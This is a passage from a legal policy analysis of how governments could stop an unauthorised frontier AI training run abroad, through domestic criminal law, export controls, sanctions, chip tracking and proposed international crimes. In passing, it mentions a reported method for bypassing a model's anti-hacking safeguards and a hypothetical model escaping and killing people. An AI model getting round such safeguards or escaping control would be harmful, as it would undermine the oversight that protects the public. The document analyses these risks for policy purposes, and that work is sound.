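The charter system would face a stricter test if a court treated model-building as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required officials who license speech to decide promptly and allow quick review by a judge. A pause lasting until a department has hired its staff would not meet that standard. Congress has much more freedom to make applicants wait when the dangerous activity is not speech, such as running a reactor.

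Rules against publishing a model or describing how to build one are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The nearest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication even though the article's author, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. Warren reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear annihilation, which would be far worse than wrongly restricting the press. Supporters of an AI ban could make almost the same argument.

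Warren's order would be a weak precedent, however. It was preliminary, and no appeals court ruled on it. It also relied on the secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act, which have no counterpart for AI research. The order also failed to keep the information secret. Within months another newspaper printed similar information, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. Someone with a model's weights could distribute copies worldwide much faster.

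### The warehouse under S. 5493

If Congress had passed the bill and the warehouse were in Ohio, the forty people could be guilty of attempt and conspiracy on the first day of a training run planned to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and of breaking the pause itself after 146 days. The ban on superintelligence probably would not apply, because a model on the scale of the leading systems of 2023 would not outperform people at most tasks or be able to destroy humanity.

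If the group's members had downloaded a model that could hack into computers, they would already be breaking the precursor ban by possessing it, even if they had obtained it before the bill passed. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize and destroy alcohol that a man had bought legally before the state banned possession. The Court reasoned that the law penalised people for keeping alcohol after the ban, not for having acquired it. A fair law would give people time to delete their copies. Dissolution would not affect the group unless it had formed a company, so the penalties would fall on the individuals.

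But the warehouse is in state B, and American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. General words such as "no person" are not normally enough. The atomic weapons statute applies to people "inside or outside of the United States" and expressly covers offences that US nationals commit abroad. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their bill deals with foreign projects mainly through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. Unless the bill includes wording like the atomic weapons statute's, prosecutors would struggle to apply it to anything done entirely in B.

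Suppose Congress adds the wording and six of the forty are US citizens. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932) that Congress can regulate its citizens' conduct abroad, so prosecutors could charge all six and have them arrested when they came home. The threat might persuade some to leave the project or give evidence about it. The other thirty-four could carry on, and B could replace the Americans with its own engineers.

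Prosecutors would have an easier case against anyone who helped from within the United States. A seventh member who wrote the training code in Boston would be developing the system in the United States, and a donor in Texas who paid for the electricity would be funding it there. Neither charge would depend on whether American law applies to conduct in B, but prosecutors would still need evidence from the warehouse to prove what the code and the money were for.

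## Cutting off chips, computing services and money

State A cannot arrest the forty people in state B, but it can put pressure on the companies that supply them. Chip makers, cloud companies and banks have property and customers to lose, so most obey. The United States has more power of this kind than any other country, because American companies design most AI chips and international payments in dollars usually pass through American banks.

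### Export licences for chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Chips as powerful as the H100 are on the controlled list, and exporters need a licence to send them to China, other countries under a US arms embargo and some other destinations. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these destinations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States.

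If B is not one of the listed countries, a dealer can usually ship the chips there without a licence. Exceptions apply to certain buyers and purposes, such as building missiles, but training a large model without permission is not in itself one of those purposes. The forty people could therefore have bought their cluster legally.

The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States. They cover resale to another foreign country or to a new owner in the same country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a dealer outside the United States may need the US government's permission to sell a processor made in Taiwan.

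The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export offences sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. Civil fines can be much larger, up to twice the value of the deal, which would be $124 million for the $62 million of chips in the warehouse. For small deals the maximum was $374,474 in January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. BIS can also bar a company from all trade in goods that BIS controls, for up to 180 days at a time and without hearing the company first, which a chip distributor might fear more than a fine.

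Anyone who buys, stores or uses a controlled item knowing that it was exported illegally also commits an offence. Training a model on the item would count as using it.

### Smuggling prosecutions

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions of 14 people. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that the buyer of one set of chips was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors in Houston allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

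The case with the largest count of equipment involves servers made by Super Micro Computer. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site, but prosecutors allege that the team saw dummies and that the real servers had gone to China. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, which would make nearly 17,000 chips in total. The indictment also describes people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. One of them, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

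In October 2026, US authorities arrested a California company owner after an FBI investigation into the alleged smuggling of more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). He has not been convicted. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. At 2025 prices, $300 million would buy about 9,600 H100s, enough for almost five warehouses.

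These quantities suggest that a private group with money could find a smuggler. Prosecution is also slow. The Taiwanese broker will not be sentenced until September 2027, 21 months after the night with the hair dryer, while the warehouse can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in five months. The threat of prison may deter dealers, but trials will rarely end in time to stop a training run.

### The order against Anthropic

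Export controls can also apply to a finished model. In January 2025 BIS created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026 (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Commerce therefore used a narrower power against Anthropic in June, an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item.

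Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It understood that the government feared a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards against hacking, but objected that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

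On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. The German broadcaster DW adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable was back on 1 July.

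The order worked within a day because Anthropic obeyed it. The company's offices, staff and bank accounts are in the United States, and its managers could have gone to prison for defying the order. A group with no offices, staff or money in the United States could ignore such an order and keep its model running. The order only restricted who could use or receive the finished models, so Anthropic could have continued training them with American employees.

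The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreigner who uses Fable sees its answers but never its weights or code. Under BIS's rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though an engineer might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The same reasoning would seem to protect a chatbot's answers, even if Commerce argued that rivals can train a copy on enough of them, a method called distillation. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government retreated a week later, so a court may never decide the point.

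Handing over the weights themselves would probably count as an export. But the rules exempt software that is widely available, so the forty people could download an open-weight model without breaking the rules.

### Rented computing and customer checks

The November 2026 rule restricts remote use by requiring data centres abroad to have a US licence for their advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Straits Times expected the rule to hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (*US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026).

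As 박 reported, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay just under the threshold and still exceed the draft treaty's limit within six weeks.

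The rule also covers computing that a company obtains through an intermediary. Data centres therefore have to identify their customers and their customers' owners, at least when a customer might be Chinese. The rule would not affect a group based in B unless B is under an arms embargo. The collective in fifteen countries would be hard to classify because it has no headquarters.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed broader checks that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office a year later and revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote use directly, was still before Congress in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling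 America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Hawley, would go further by banning exports of AI technology, including cloud services, to China. It also targets a country, so it would not cover a private group elsewhere.

Identity checks are only as reliable as the documents customers provide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses a proposal to check the chips instead. An auditor would send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

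### Blacklists and frozen assets

The US government can also name a group and forbid others to deal with it. It has three main lists.

| List | What officials must find | Who decides | Maximum prison term for breaking the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A significant risk of activity against US security or foreign policy | A committee of several departments | 20 years |
| Treasury sanctions list | That the person fits the terms of a presidential order | Treasury | 20 years |
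| Foreign terrorist organisations | Terrorism, or the ability and intent to commit it, that threatens Americans or US security | Secretary of State | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

The Entity List would be the easiest measure to use against the group in the warehouse, because officials need only specific facts that give reasonable cause for concern, not proof of a crime. Once the group was listed, suppliers anywhere would need a licence to send it controlled goods. But suppliers have to recognise the customer, and forty people with no company name could order through a new company each month.

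The president would use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to freeze the group's money. Under the act, the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat and issues an order describing whom Treasury may list. Once Treasury lists someone, American banks must freeze that person's property, and other Americans may not do business with them. An order from 2015 already covers people behind serious cyberattacks, but training a model would not by itself meet its terms. A president could sign a new order without waiting for Congress.

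Sanctions can extend to computing. Harvard Law Review notes that those on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the 1977 act protects trade in "informational materials", a category meant for works such as books and films. The customer who sued in June argued that this category includes Fable and its answers. If a court agreed, sanctions could still freeze a developer's bank account but could not stop people from exchanging the model.

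Sanctions can also be difficult to apply to software that nobody owns. In 2022 Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. A federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that Treasury could not block the parts of the program that nobody could alter or control, because they were not anyone's property. If a group released copies of its model weights to the public, it might make a similar argument about those copies.

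### Why terrorist designation fits badly

Designating a group as a terrorist organisation is a powerful measure because anyone who knowingly gave the group money, equipment or expert advice would commit a crime. A programmer in the United States who knowingly corrected the group's code, for example, could go to prison. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld this ban even for people who wanted to teach listed groups how to petition the United Nations.

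However, the statute defines terrorist activity by acts such as hijacking, assassination and the use of biological weapons or explosives. The alternative ground is terrorism, which means politically motivated violence against non-combatants. The forty people have attacked nobody and have no known political aim, so the secretary of state would have to find that they intend violence. The statute also covers only foreign organisations, so it would not apply to the same group if it were based in Ohio.

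British law is slightly broader because its definition of terrorism can include seriously disrupting an electronic system. But the act must be meant to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The definition could cover a group that used its model to shut down hospitals for a cause, but not one that was only training a model.

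The United States did not list Aum Shinrikyo as a foreign terrorist organization until 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack. In 2025 it stretched the category to include several drug cartels, which mainly seek profit but do kill people. Listing the warehouse group would mean treating a possible accident as planned violence. Other governments might then reasonably wonder which research groups the United States would list next.

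### Seizing the hardware

A court could confiscate the chips. In the United States, a person convicted of an export offence forfeits the goods involved and any property used to commit the offence. Officers can also seize controlled goods before they leave the country illegally.

If the hardware is abroad, an American judge can issue a warrant for it, but local police will act on the warrant only if their own law allows. In 2022, for example, a US court issued a warrant for the yacht *Amadea*, which it linked to a sanctioned Russian billionaire. A court in Fiji, where the yacht was docked, agreed to enforce the warrant, and American officials sailed the yacht away after Fiji's highest court dismissed an appeal.

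A seizure at the warehouse would also require B's judges to cooperate. They might well refuse, because many countries apply the same test to seizures as to extradition, and the training is not a crime in B. B could still seize the chips for a reason unrelated to the training, such as customs fraud. If the group had bought the chips on credit and stopped paying, the lender might be able to repossess them, whatever they were used for.

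### Tracking chips and switching them off

Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, an approach they call compute security. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Reliable companies could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, and tamper-evident cameras would watch the chips between visits. Owners would have to prove they had destroyed worn-out chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

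They would also update the software built into the chips. One update could let a chip estimate its location by exchanging signals with computers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This method is accurate enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. Other updates could make a chip connect only to approved chips or stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission.

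Permission that expires would be the most useful feature against the warehouse. A location check would find nothing wrong, because the chips are legally in B. But an authority could stop the cluster by refusing to renew the chips' permission. Whoever controlled the renewals could also shut down a hospital or a bank in B, so other governments would have good reason to object. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these measures are imperfect and would only supplement export controls. They expect the protections to spread gradually as owners replace old chips.

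Belfield proposes an international Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to sell the most advanced chips to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. The plan starts with a register that gives each chip a unique number, then adds random audits and security features on the chips. The agreement would give governments a reason to regulate, but it would also penalise everyone in a country that did not, so B's universities would lose access to new chips along with the forty people.

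### Chips from elsewhere and the cost to lawful users

All these plans depend on a few companies controlling the supply. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while goods controlled for their nuclear uses have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But a buyer that Nvidia refuses may be able to turn to Huawei. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, though that might not deter a group already defying its regulator. Frequent refusals by Washington will also give its competitors more customers.

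Exempting American companies creates another gap. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The November rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is based, so it should cover some of these firms if they report their ownership honestly.

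Much of the harm from these measures falls on lawful users. The June order cut off Anthropic's American customers, although it was not aimed at them. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that the November rule would reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia. Malaysia was meanwhile considering its own law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips. Such a law might work better than an American licence, because Malaysian officials can enter the data centres.

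### The warehouse after its chips have arrived

Most of these tools would come too late to stop the warehouse. If A is the United States, it could put the group on the Entity List and cut off its spare parts, but the group could probably finish its run without them. Meta recorded about 220 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the warehouse would have about 70 faults in five months. Even if every fault permanently disabled a chip, the group would lose less than 4 per cent of its cluster. Over the four years needed to reach 10²⁶ operations, it could lose more than a third, so an embargo would matter more for a longer run.

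Freezing the group's money would also have little effect on a short training run. The group has already paid for its chips, and five months of electricity would cost about $1 million at 3 megawatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It could pay B's power company in local currency, without using an American bank. Sanctions would be more effective if they deterred B's banks from dealing with the group, or persuaded some of the forty to leave because they could no longer travel or use their savings abroad.

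State A would be in a stronger position if it found that a dealer had lied to get the chips to B and that the group knew about the lie. The forty people would then be committing an American offence by using the chips. A could charge them without a new AI law, and B might be more willing to help A act against smuggled goods than against research its own law allows.

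## Proposals for an international crime

State A could try only a few of the forty people in the warehouse under its own law, and state B has no law against what they are doing. An international crime might close that gap by letting other countries, or an international court, try any member of the group. No existing international crime covers AI development. Some writers propose creating one by extending crimes against humanity or by adding an offence of endangering everyone. Governments have usually dealt with new dangers, such as aircraft hijacking, through a treaty whose members ban the act and promise to prosecute suspects or hand them over.

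### Could building superintelligence be a crime against humanity?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves each member to punish banned research under its own law, with penalties severe enough to deter it. In a footnote, they suggest that members might explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This wording could refer only to someone who wants to harm humanity, which would cover almost nobody, or to anyone who tries to develop ASI despite the danger, potentially including much of the AI industry.

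The best-known definition of crimes against humanity is in the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). More than 120 states have joined, but not the United States, China or Russia. The court can normally act only if the crime happened in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one, unless the UN Security Council refers the situation to it. Some national courts can go further. German courts, for example, have universal jurisdiction over crimes against humanity, which means they can try these crimes regardless of where they happened or who committed them. In 2022 a court in Koblenz convicted a former Syrian intelligence officer of crimes in Damascus.

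The Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) defines a crime against humanity as murder, extermination, torture or any of eight other kinds of act, when a person commits it as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and knows of the attack.

The warehouse case does not meet the first requirement, because the forty have committed none of the listed acts. There is no attack either, since an attack must involve several of those acts and further a state's or organisation's policy to carry out such an attack. ICC judges disagreed about what counts as an organisation when they considered the violence after Kenya's 2007 election. The majority thought that any group able to violate basic human values might qualify, while Judge Hans-Peter Kaul thought the group had to be more like a state. Even on the majority's view, the group would need a policy of attacking civilians, and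 the forty plan only to train a model.

If the model later escaped and killed thousands of people, prosecutors would still have to prove intent. Article 30, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009 ICC judges held in the *Bemba* case that awareness of a mere risk is not enough, so a developer who put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent would not meet the knowledge requirement.

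A doomsday cult that built a model to kill everyone would meet the intent requirement. The Statute also covers attempts, so the cult might be guilty of attempted extermination once it began to use the model, though probably not while still training it. The same charge would apply if the cult used a pathogen, so prosecutors would not need a special rule about superintelligence.

Genocide fits the cult less well because it requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and the cult does not choose its victims on those grounds. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a separate crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, with its own convention. It focuses mainly on the risk that new technologies could let many governments and private groups cause human extinction on their own. The warehouse group would not be guilty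 of omnicide either, because its members do not want to destroy anyone.

ICC judges could not close these gaps by interpreting the Statute broadly. Article 22 forbids them to convict anyone for conduct that was not a crime within the court's jurisdiction at the time, and requires them to read definitions strictly and not extend them by analogy. Member states would have to amend the Statute, which takes a two-thirds majority. Even then, the court could not try the new crime if it was committed in a member state that had not accepted the amendment, or by a citizen of such a state. Members agreed on a definition of aggression, the last new crime to be added, in 2010, but the court could not try anyone for it until July 2018.

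In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes committed with computers. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the policy treats the Statute as applying fully to conduct in cyberspace. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction. So if the forty used their model to cut power to A's hospitals in a campaign to kill patients, their use of a computer would be no defence, but training the model would remain outside the Statute.

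### McKinnon's crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes a crime called postericide, which does not require a victim. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

The conduct must create or worsen what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. In the first of her two climate examples, a US president withdraws from the Paris Agreement, China does the same, the weakened agreement achieves little, and the world warms by 7°C. In the second, a company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then collapses in a financial crash, and temperatures rise sharply when the spraying stops. She mentions AI as a possible cause of catastrophe but does not apply the crime to AI developers.

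McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. To convict a drunk driver, prosecutors only have to show that the driver was over the alcohol limit, not that the driver nearly hit someone. Lawmakers set the limit by looking at how often people with that much alcohol in their blood cause deaths. Similarly, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused's conduct was of a type that creates an extinction mechanism, not that humanity came close to extinction. McKinnon says that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, though such offences are common in national law.

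McKinnon argues that people living close to extinction would lose the security they need to enjoy any of their rights, including reliable access to food and safety from violence. Her justification does not depend on the loss of future generations or of human knowledge. On one theory she discusses, from the philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, international criminal law exists to protect basic rights from widespread or systematic violation, and a state that fails to protect those rights loses its claim to keep outsiders from intervening. The philosopher Antony Duff sees a trial as a community calling a wrongdoer to account. McKinnon reasons that when someone endangers everyone, that community is humanity as a whole.

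The philosopher Larry May's theory poses a harder problem for McKinnon. May thinks that international crimes usually harm humanity by attacking people for belonging to a particular group, such as a religion. Postericide endangers everyone alike, so it would not qualify. McKinnon answers that this focus on groups is the weakest part of May's theory, because any serious violation of a person's rights denies that person's individuality, regardless of why the attacker chose them.

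These arguments make a good case that endangering humanity is serious enough to be an international crime. They are less help in deciding who has committed it. McKinnon adopts a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people should act without waiting for a precise probability if three conditions hold:

- the possible loss is massive
- the way it would happen is well understood, and the conditions for it are building up
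- prevention would not cost too much

Climate change meets the second condition much more easily than AI does. McKinnon herself puts AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. A model that helps people make a pathogen would be a stronger case than a general-purpose model, because scientists know how epidemics spread. The comparison with drunk driving has the same weakness. Researchers can count the deaths drunk drivers cause, but nobody has data linking a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP to deaths.

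### Developers who think their work is safe

The forty people may have different beliefs about their project. A member who thinks extinction is impossible would not be guilty of postericide, because McKinnon's version of recklessness requires awareness of the danger. A second member might think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction, but believe that a less careful group will build the same system if theirs does not.

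McKinnon describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. On a literal reading, someone who knows about the danger but thinks it is justified would be acquitted. Many national laws avoid this by having the court decide whether the risk the accused consciously took was justifiable. An international crime would need the same rule, or developers could escape conviction if they sincerely believed that they were the responsible ones.

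Recklessness would still be easier to prove than intent. An article on Just Security argues that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield developers from laws that apply only if they acted knowingly or wilfully. Under a recklessness standard, releasing a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict might itself count as reckless. Some national laws already punish reckless endangerment, but *The AI X-Risk Lawsuit Waiting to Happen*, a post by a non-lawyer on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the bar for using them against AI developers in the United States seems high.

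The Promise Institute for Human Rights' *The Crime of Ecocide* gives a more cautious definition, which an expert panel drafted to add environmental destruction to the Rome Statute. The accused must know that the act is very likely to do serious harm to the environment, over a large area or for a long time. The act must also be unlawful, or show reckless disregard for damage that would clearly be excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Statute in 2024, but the member states have not adopted the proposal.

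If lawmakers copied this definition for AI, a developer could argue that the model was likely to cure diseases. The forty would probably not need that argument, because a model on the scale of the leading systems of 2023 does not create a substantial likelihood of human extinction. They should therefore be acquitted regardless of what they believed.

McKinnon also worries that a new crime could weaken international criminal law, which is already fragile, and could lead offenders to hide what they are doing. Secrecy is a particular problem with AI because outsiders depend on informants. A developer who reported that a model had nearly escaped would be giving prosecutors evidence of recklessness. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting people who report a danger promptly and stop the work.

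### Pirates and the "enemy of all humanity"

Supporters of universal jurisdiction often point to piracy. For centuries, any state that caught a pirate could try him, whatever his nationality or that of his victims. Lawyers called the pirate *hostis humani generis*, the enemy of all humanity. If states had this power because piracy threatened everyone, the case for universal jurisdiction over someone who risked human extinction would seem much stronger.

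Luban (2018), in *The Enemy of All Humanity*, traces the phrase to the Roman statesman Cicero, who called pirates the common enemy of all and thought nobody had to keep a promise to them. Later writers applied the label to slave traders, torturers and people who commit genocide. The philosopher Hannah Arendt used it in her account of Israel's 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust.

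The label "enemy of humanity" can also be an excuse for killing people without a trial. The German jurist Carl Schmitt warned that a government that claims to fight for humanity may deny that its enemies are human and treat them as outlaws. During the French Revolution, the Jacobins used the label to justify summary executions. Luban accepts the danger but defends the label on the condition that the people it is applied to are treated as criminals, with a fair trial and humane punishment, and not as outlaws or military targets. The MIRI draft treaty does not meet this condition, because it would allow strikes without a hearing on people whom it presumes to be seeking superintelligence.

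Kontorovich argues in *The Piracy Analogy* that supporters have the history wrong. Piracy was robbery at sea, and earlier generations did not consider robbery one of the worst crimes. Governments even licensed private ships, called privateers, to rob enemy merchants, and often took a share. People considered massacres far worse, yet the law did not let every state try those responsible. Kontorovich suggests that pirates were a special case because no state protected them, so trying them was unlikely to provoke another government.

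The warehouse is very different, because it is on B's territory and B tolerates it. If another country tried B's citizens for work that B allows, B would have good reason to object. A group on a ship without a flag would be closer to Kontorovich's pirates, but its members would not be pirates, because piracy in the modern law of the sea generally involves violence, detention or robbery against another vessel.

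Kontorovich's history means that A cannot simply declare AI developers to be like pirates and expect other governments to accept the comparison. It does not show that universal jurisdiction is always wrong. States can agree to new rules, and the Koblenz conviction rests on a modern German statute.

States generally needed treaties to extend the law of piracy. Alcaide Fernández (2012), in *Hostes humani generis*, notes that Britain tried from 1822 to have the slave trade treated as piracy. By 1882 states had instead made more than fifty bilateral agreements that allowed searches of suspected slave ships. A 1922 treaty would have let any member punish people who broke its rules on submarine warfare "as if for an act of piracy", but France did not ratify it and it never took effect.

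In *Piracy on the Internet High Seas*, Parker proposes extending universal jurisdiction to cybercriminals. His main example is the Love Bug virus, which spread from the Philippines in 2000 and caused about $10 billion in damage. Its author escaped prosecution because the Philippines had not yet made such acts a crime. Parker argues that if any country could try cybercriminals, they would be afraid to travel abroad, even if their own government protected them.

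The virus example offers weaker support for universal jurisdiction than it seems to. The many countries where the virus did damage could already claim jurisdiction over harm on their own territory. They struggled to get hold of the suspect, and universal jurisdiction would not have made the Philippines hand him over. Universal jurisdiction would make more difference in the warehouse case, because the warehouse has not yet harmed anyone and other countries therefore cannot claim jurisdiction based on harm in their territory.

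Universal jurisdiction over reckless AI development would also apply to the leading companies. A prosecutor in any country could decide that OpenAI or Anthropic was endangering humanity and have one of its engineers arrested on holiday there. Some campaigners might welcome that, but a government could also use the power to harass a rival country's scientists, and the United States and China would be unlikely to accept universal jurisdiction.

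### Treaties to prosecute or extradite

A treaty can limit this risk by defining the offence precisely and stating who must act. The 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite that person or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Many later treaties, including the UN Convention against Torture, copied this rule.

States can sue one another to enforce the duty to prosecute or extradite suspects. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom victims accused of torture, lived in Senegal for years without facing trial. Belgium sued Senegal, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had to submit the case to prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016, more than 25 years after he lost power. The case shows that the system can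 work, but also that a reluctant state can delay prosecution for much longer than it takes to train a model.

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, shows what an AI treaty might contain. Each member must make the listed acts crimes under its own law, with penalties that reflect their gravity. It must have jurisdiction over acts on its territory or by its citizens, and over any suspect on its territory whom it does not extradite. A member may not refuse extradition just because the offence was political, but it may refuse if it has good reason to think the request is a pretext for punishing someone for their religion, nationality or political opinions. Suspects also have a right to fair treatment, which helps meet Luban's condition.

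The Nuclear Terrorism Convention's definition of the crime would be a poor model for an offence of unauthorised frontier AI development. It covers people who make a nuclear device or possess radioactive material, but only if they intend to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. An equivalent AI offence would apply to a doomsday cult that intended such harm, but not to a group that developed frontier AI without authorisation and had no such intent.

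The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material contains an offence closer to the endangerment McKinnon has in mind, though national courts try it. The offence is to handle nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage to property. The handling must be intentional, but the person need not want to hurt anyone.

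An AI treaty could punish people who knowingly train a model above a set limit without permission, with longer sentences for those who intended to cause mass death or knew it was likely.

Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. (The Security Council can order all states to pass criminal laws, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540.)

### Does the UN cybercrime convention already cover this?

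The UN Convention against Cybercrime covers several things a dangerous group might do, but not AI training itself. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state joins.

If the forty broke into a company's computers to steal a model's weights, that would be illegal access under the convention. If they used a model to disable A's power grid, that would be interference with a computer system. Article 11 also applies before an attack, to people who make, obtain or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, if they intend it to be used that way. A general-purpose model would not normally qualify, even if it was very good at hacking. But if the forty retrained a downloaded model mainly to break into A's power stations, and meant to use it, they could be guilty as soon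 as they had made it. The article exempts authorised security testing.

The convention's duty to prosecute is weaker than the one in the nuclear terrorism convention. If a member refuses to extradite a suspect because the suspect is its own citizen, it must be able to try them, but this is optional if it refuses for another reason. Extradition is also subject to the usual rule that the act must be a crime in both countries.

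The rules on evidence may be more useful to A. Members can ask one another for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, including crimes that the convention does not list. If A punished unauthorised training that severely, it could ask another member for training records that the group had stored with a cloud company there. The other country could refuse if such training was legal under its own law. Human rights groups objected to the breadth of these rules during the negotiations because governments could use them to pursue journalists and dissidents.

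### When members of the group travel

Suppose that A and a third country, C, join a new AI treaty that includes the nuclear terrorism convention's rule on suspects, but B does not. The treaty bans unauthorised training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold the warehouse would pass after about two weeks. The table compares this treaty with present law and with a universal crime of recklessly endangering humanity.

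| Member of the group | Present law | Universal crime | New treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of A who returns home | A may prosecute if its law covers citizens abroad | A may prosecute | A must submit the case to prosecutors |
| Citizen of B who visits A | A would have to rely on the disputed security ground | A may prosecute | A must submit the case to prosecutors, or extradite |
| Citizen of B who changes planes in C | C can usually extradite to A only if C also bans the training | C may prosecute, but need not | C must extradite or submit the case to prosecutors |
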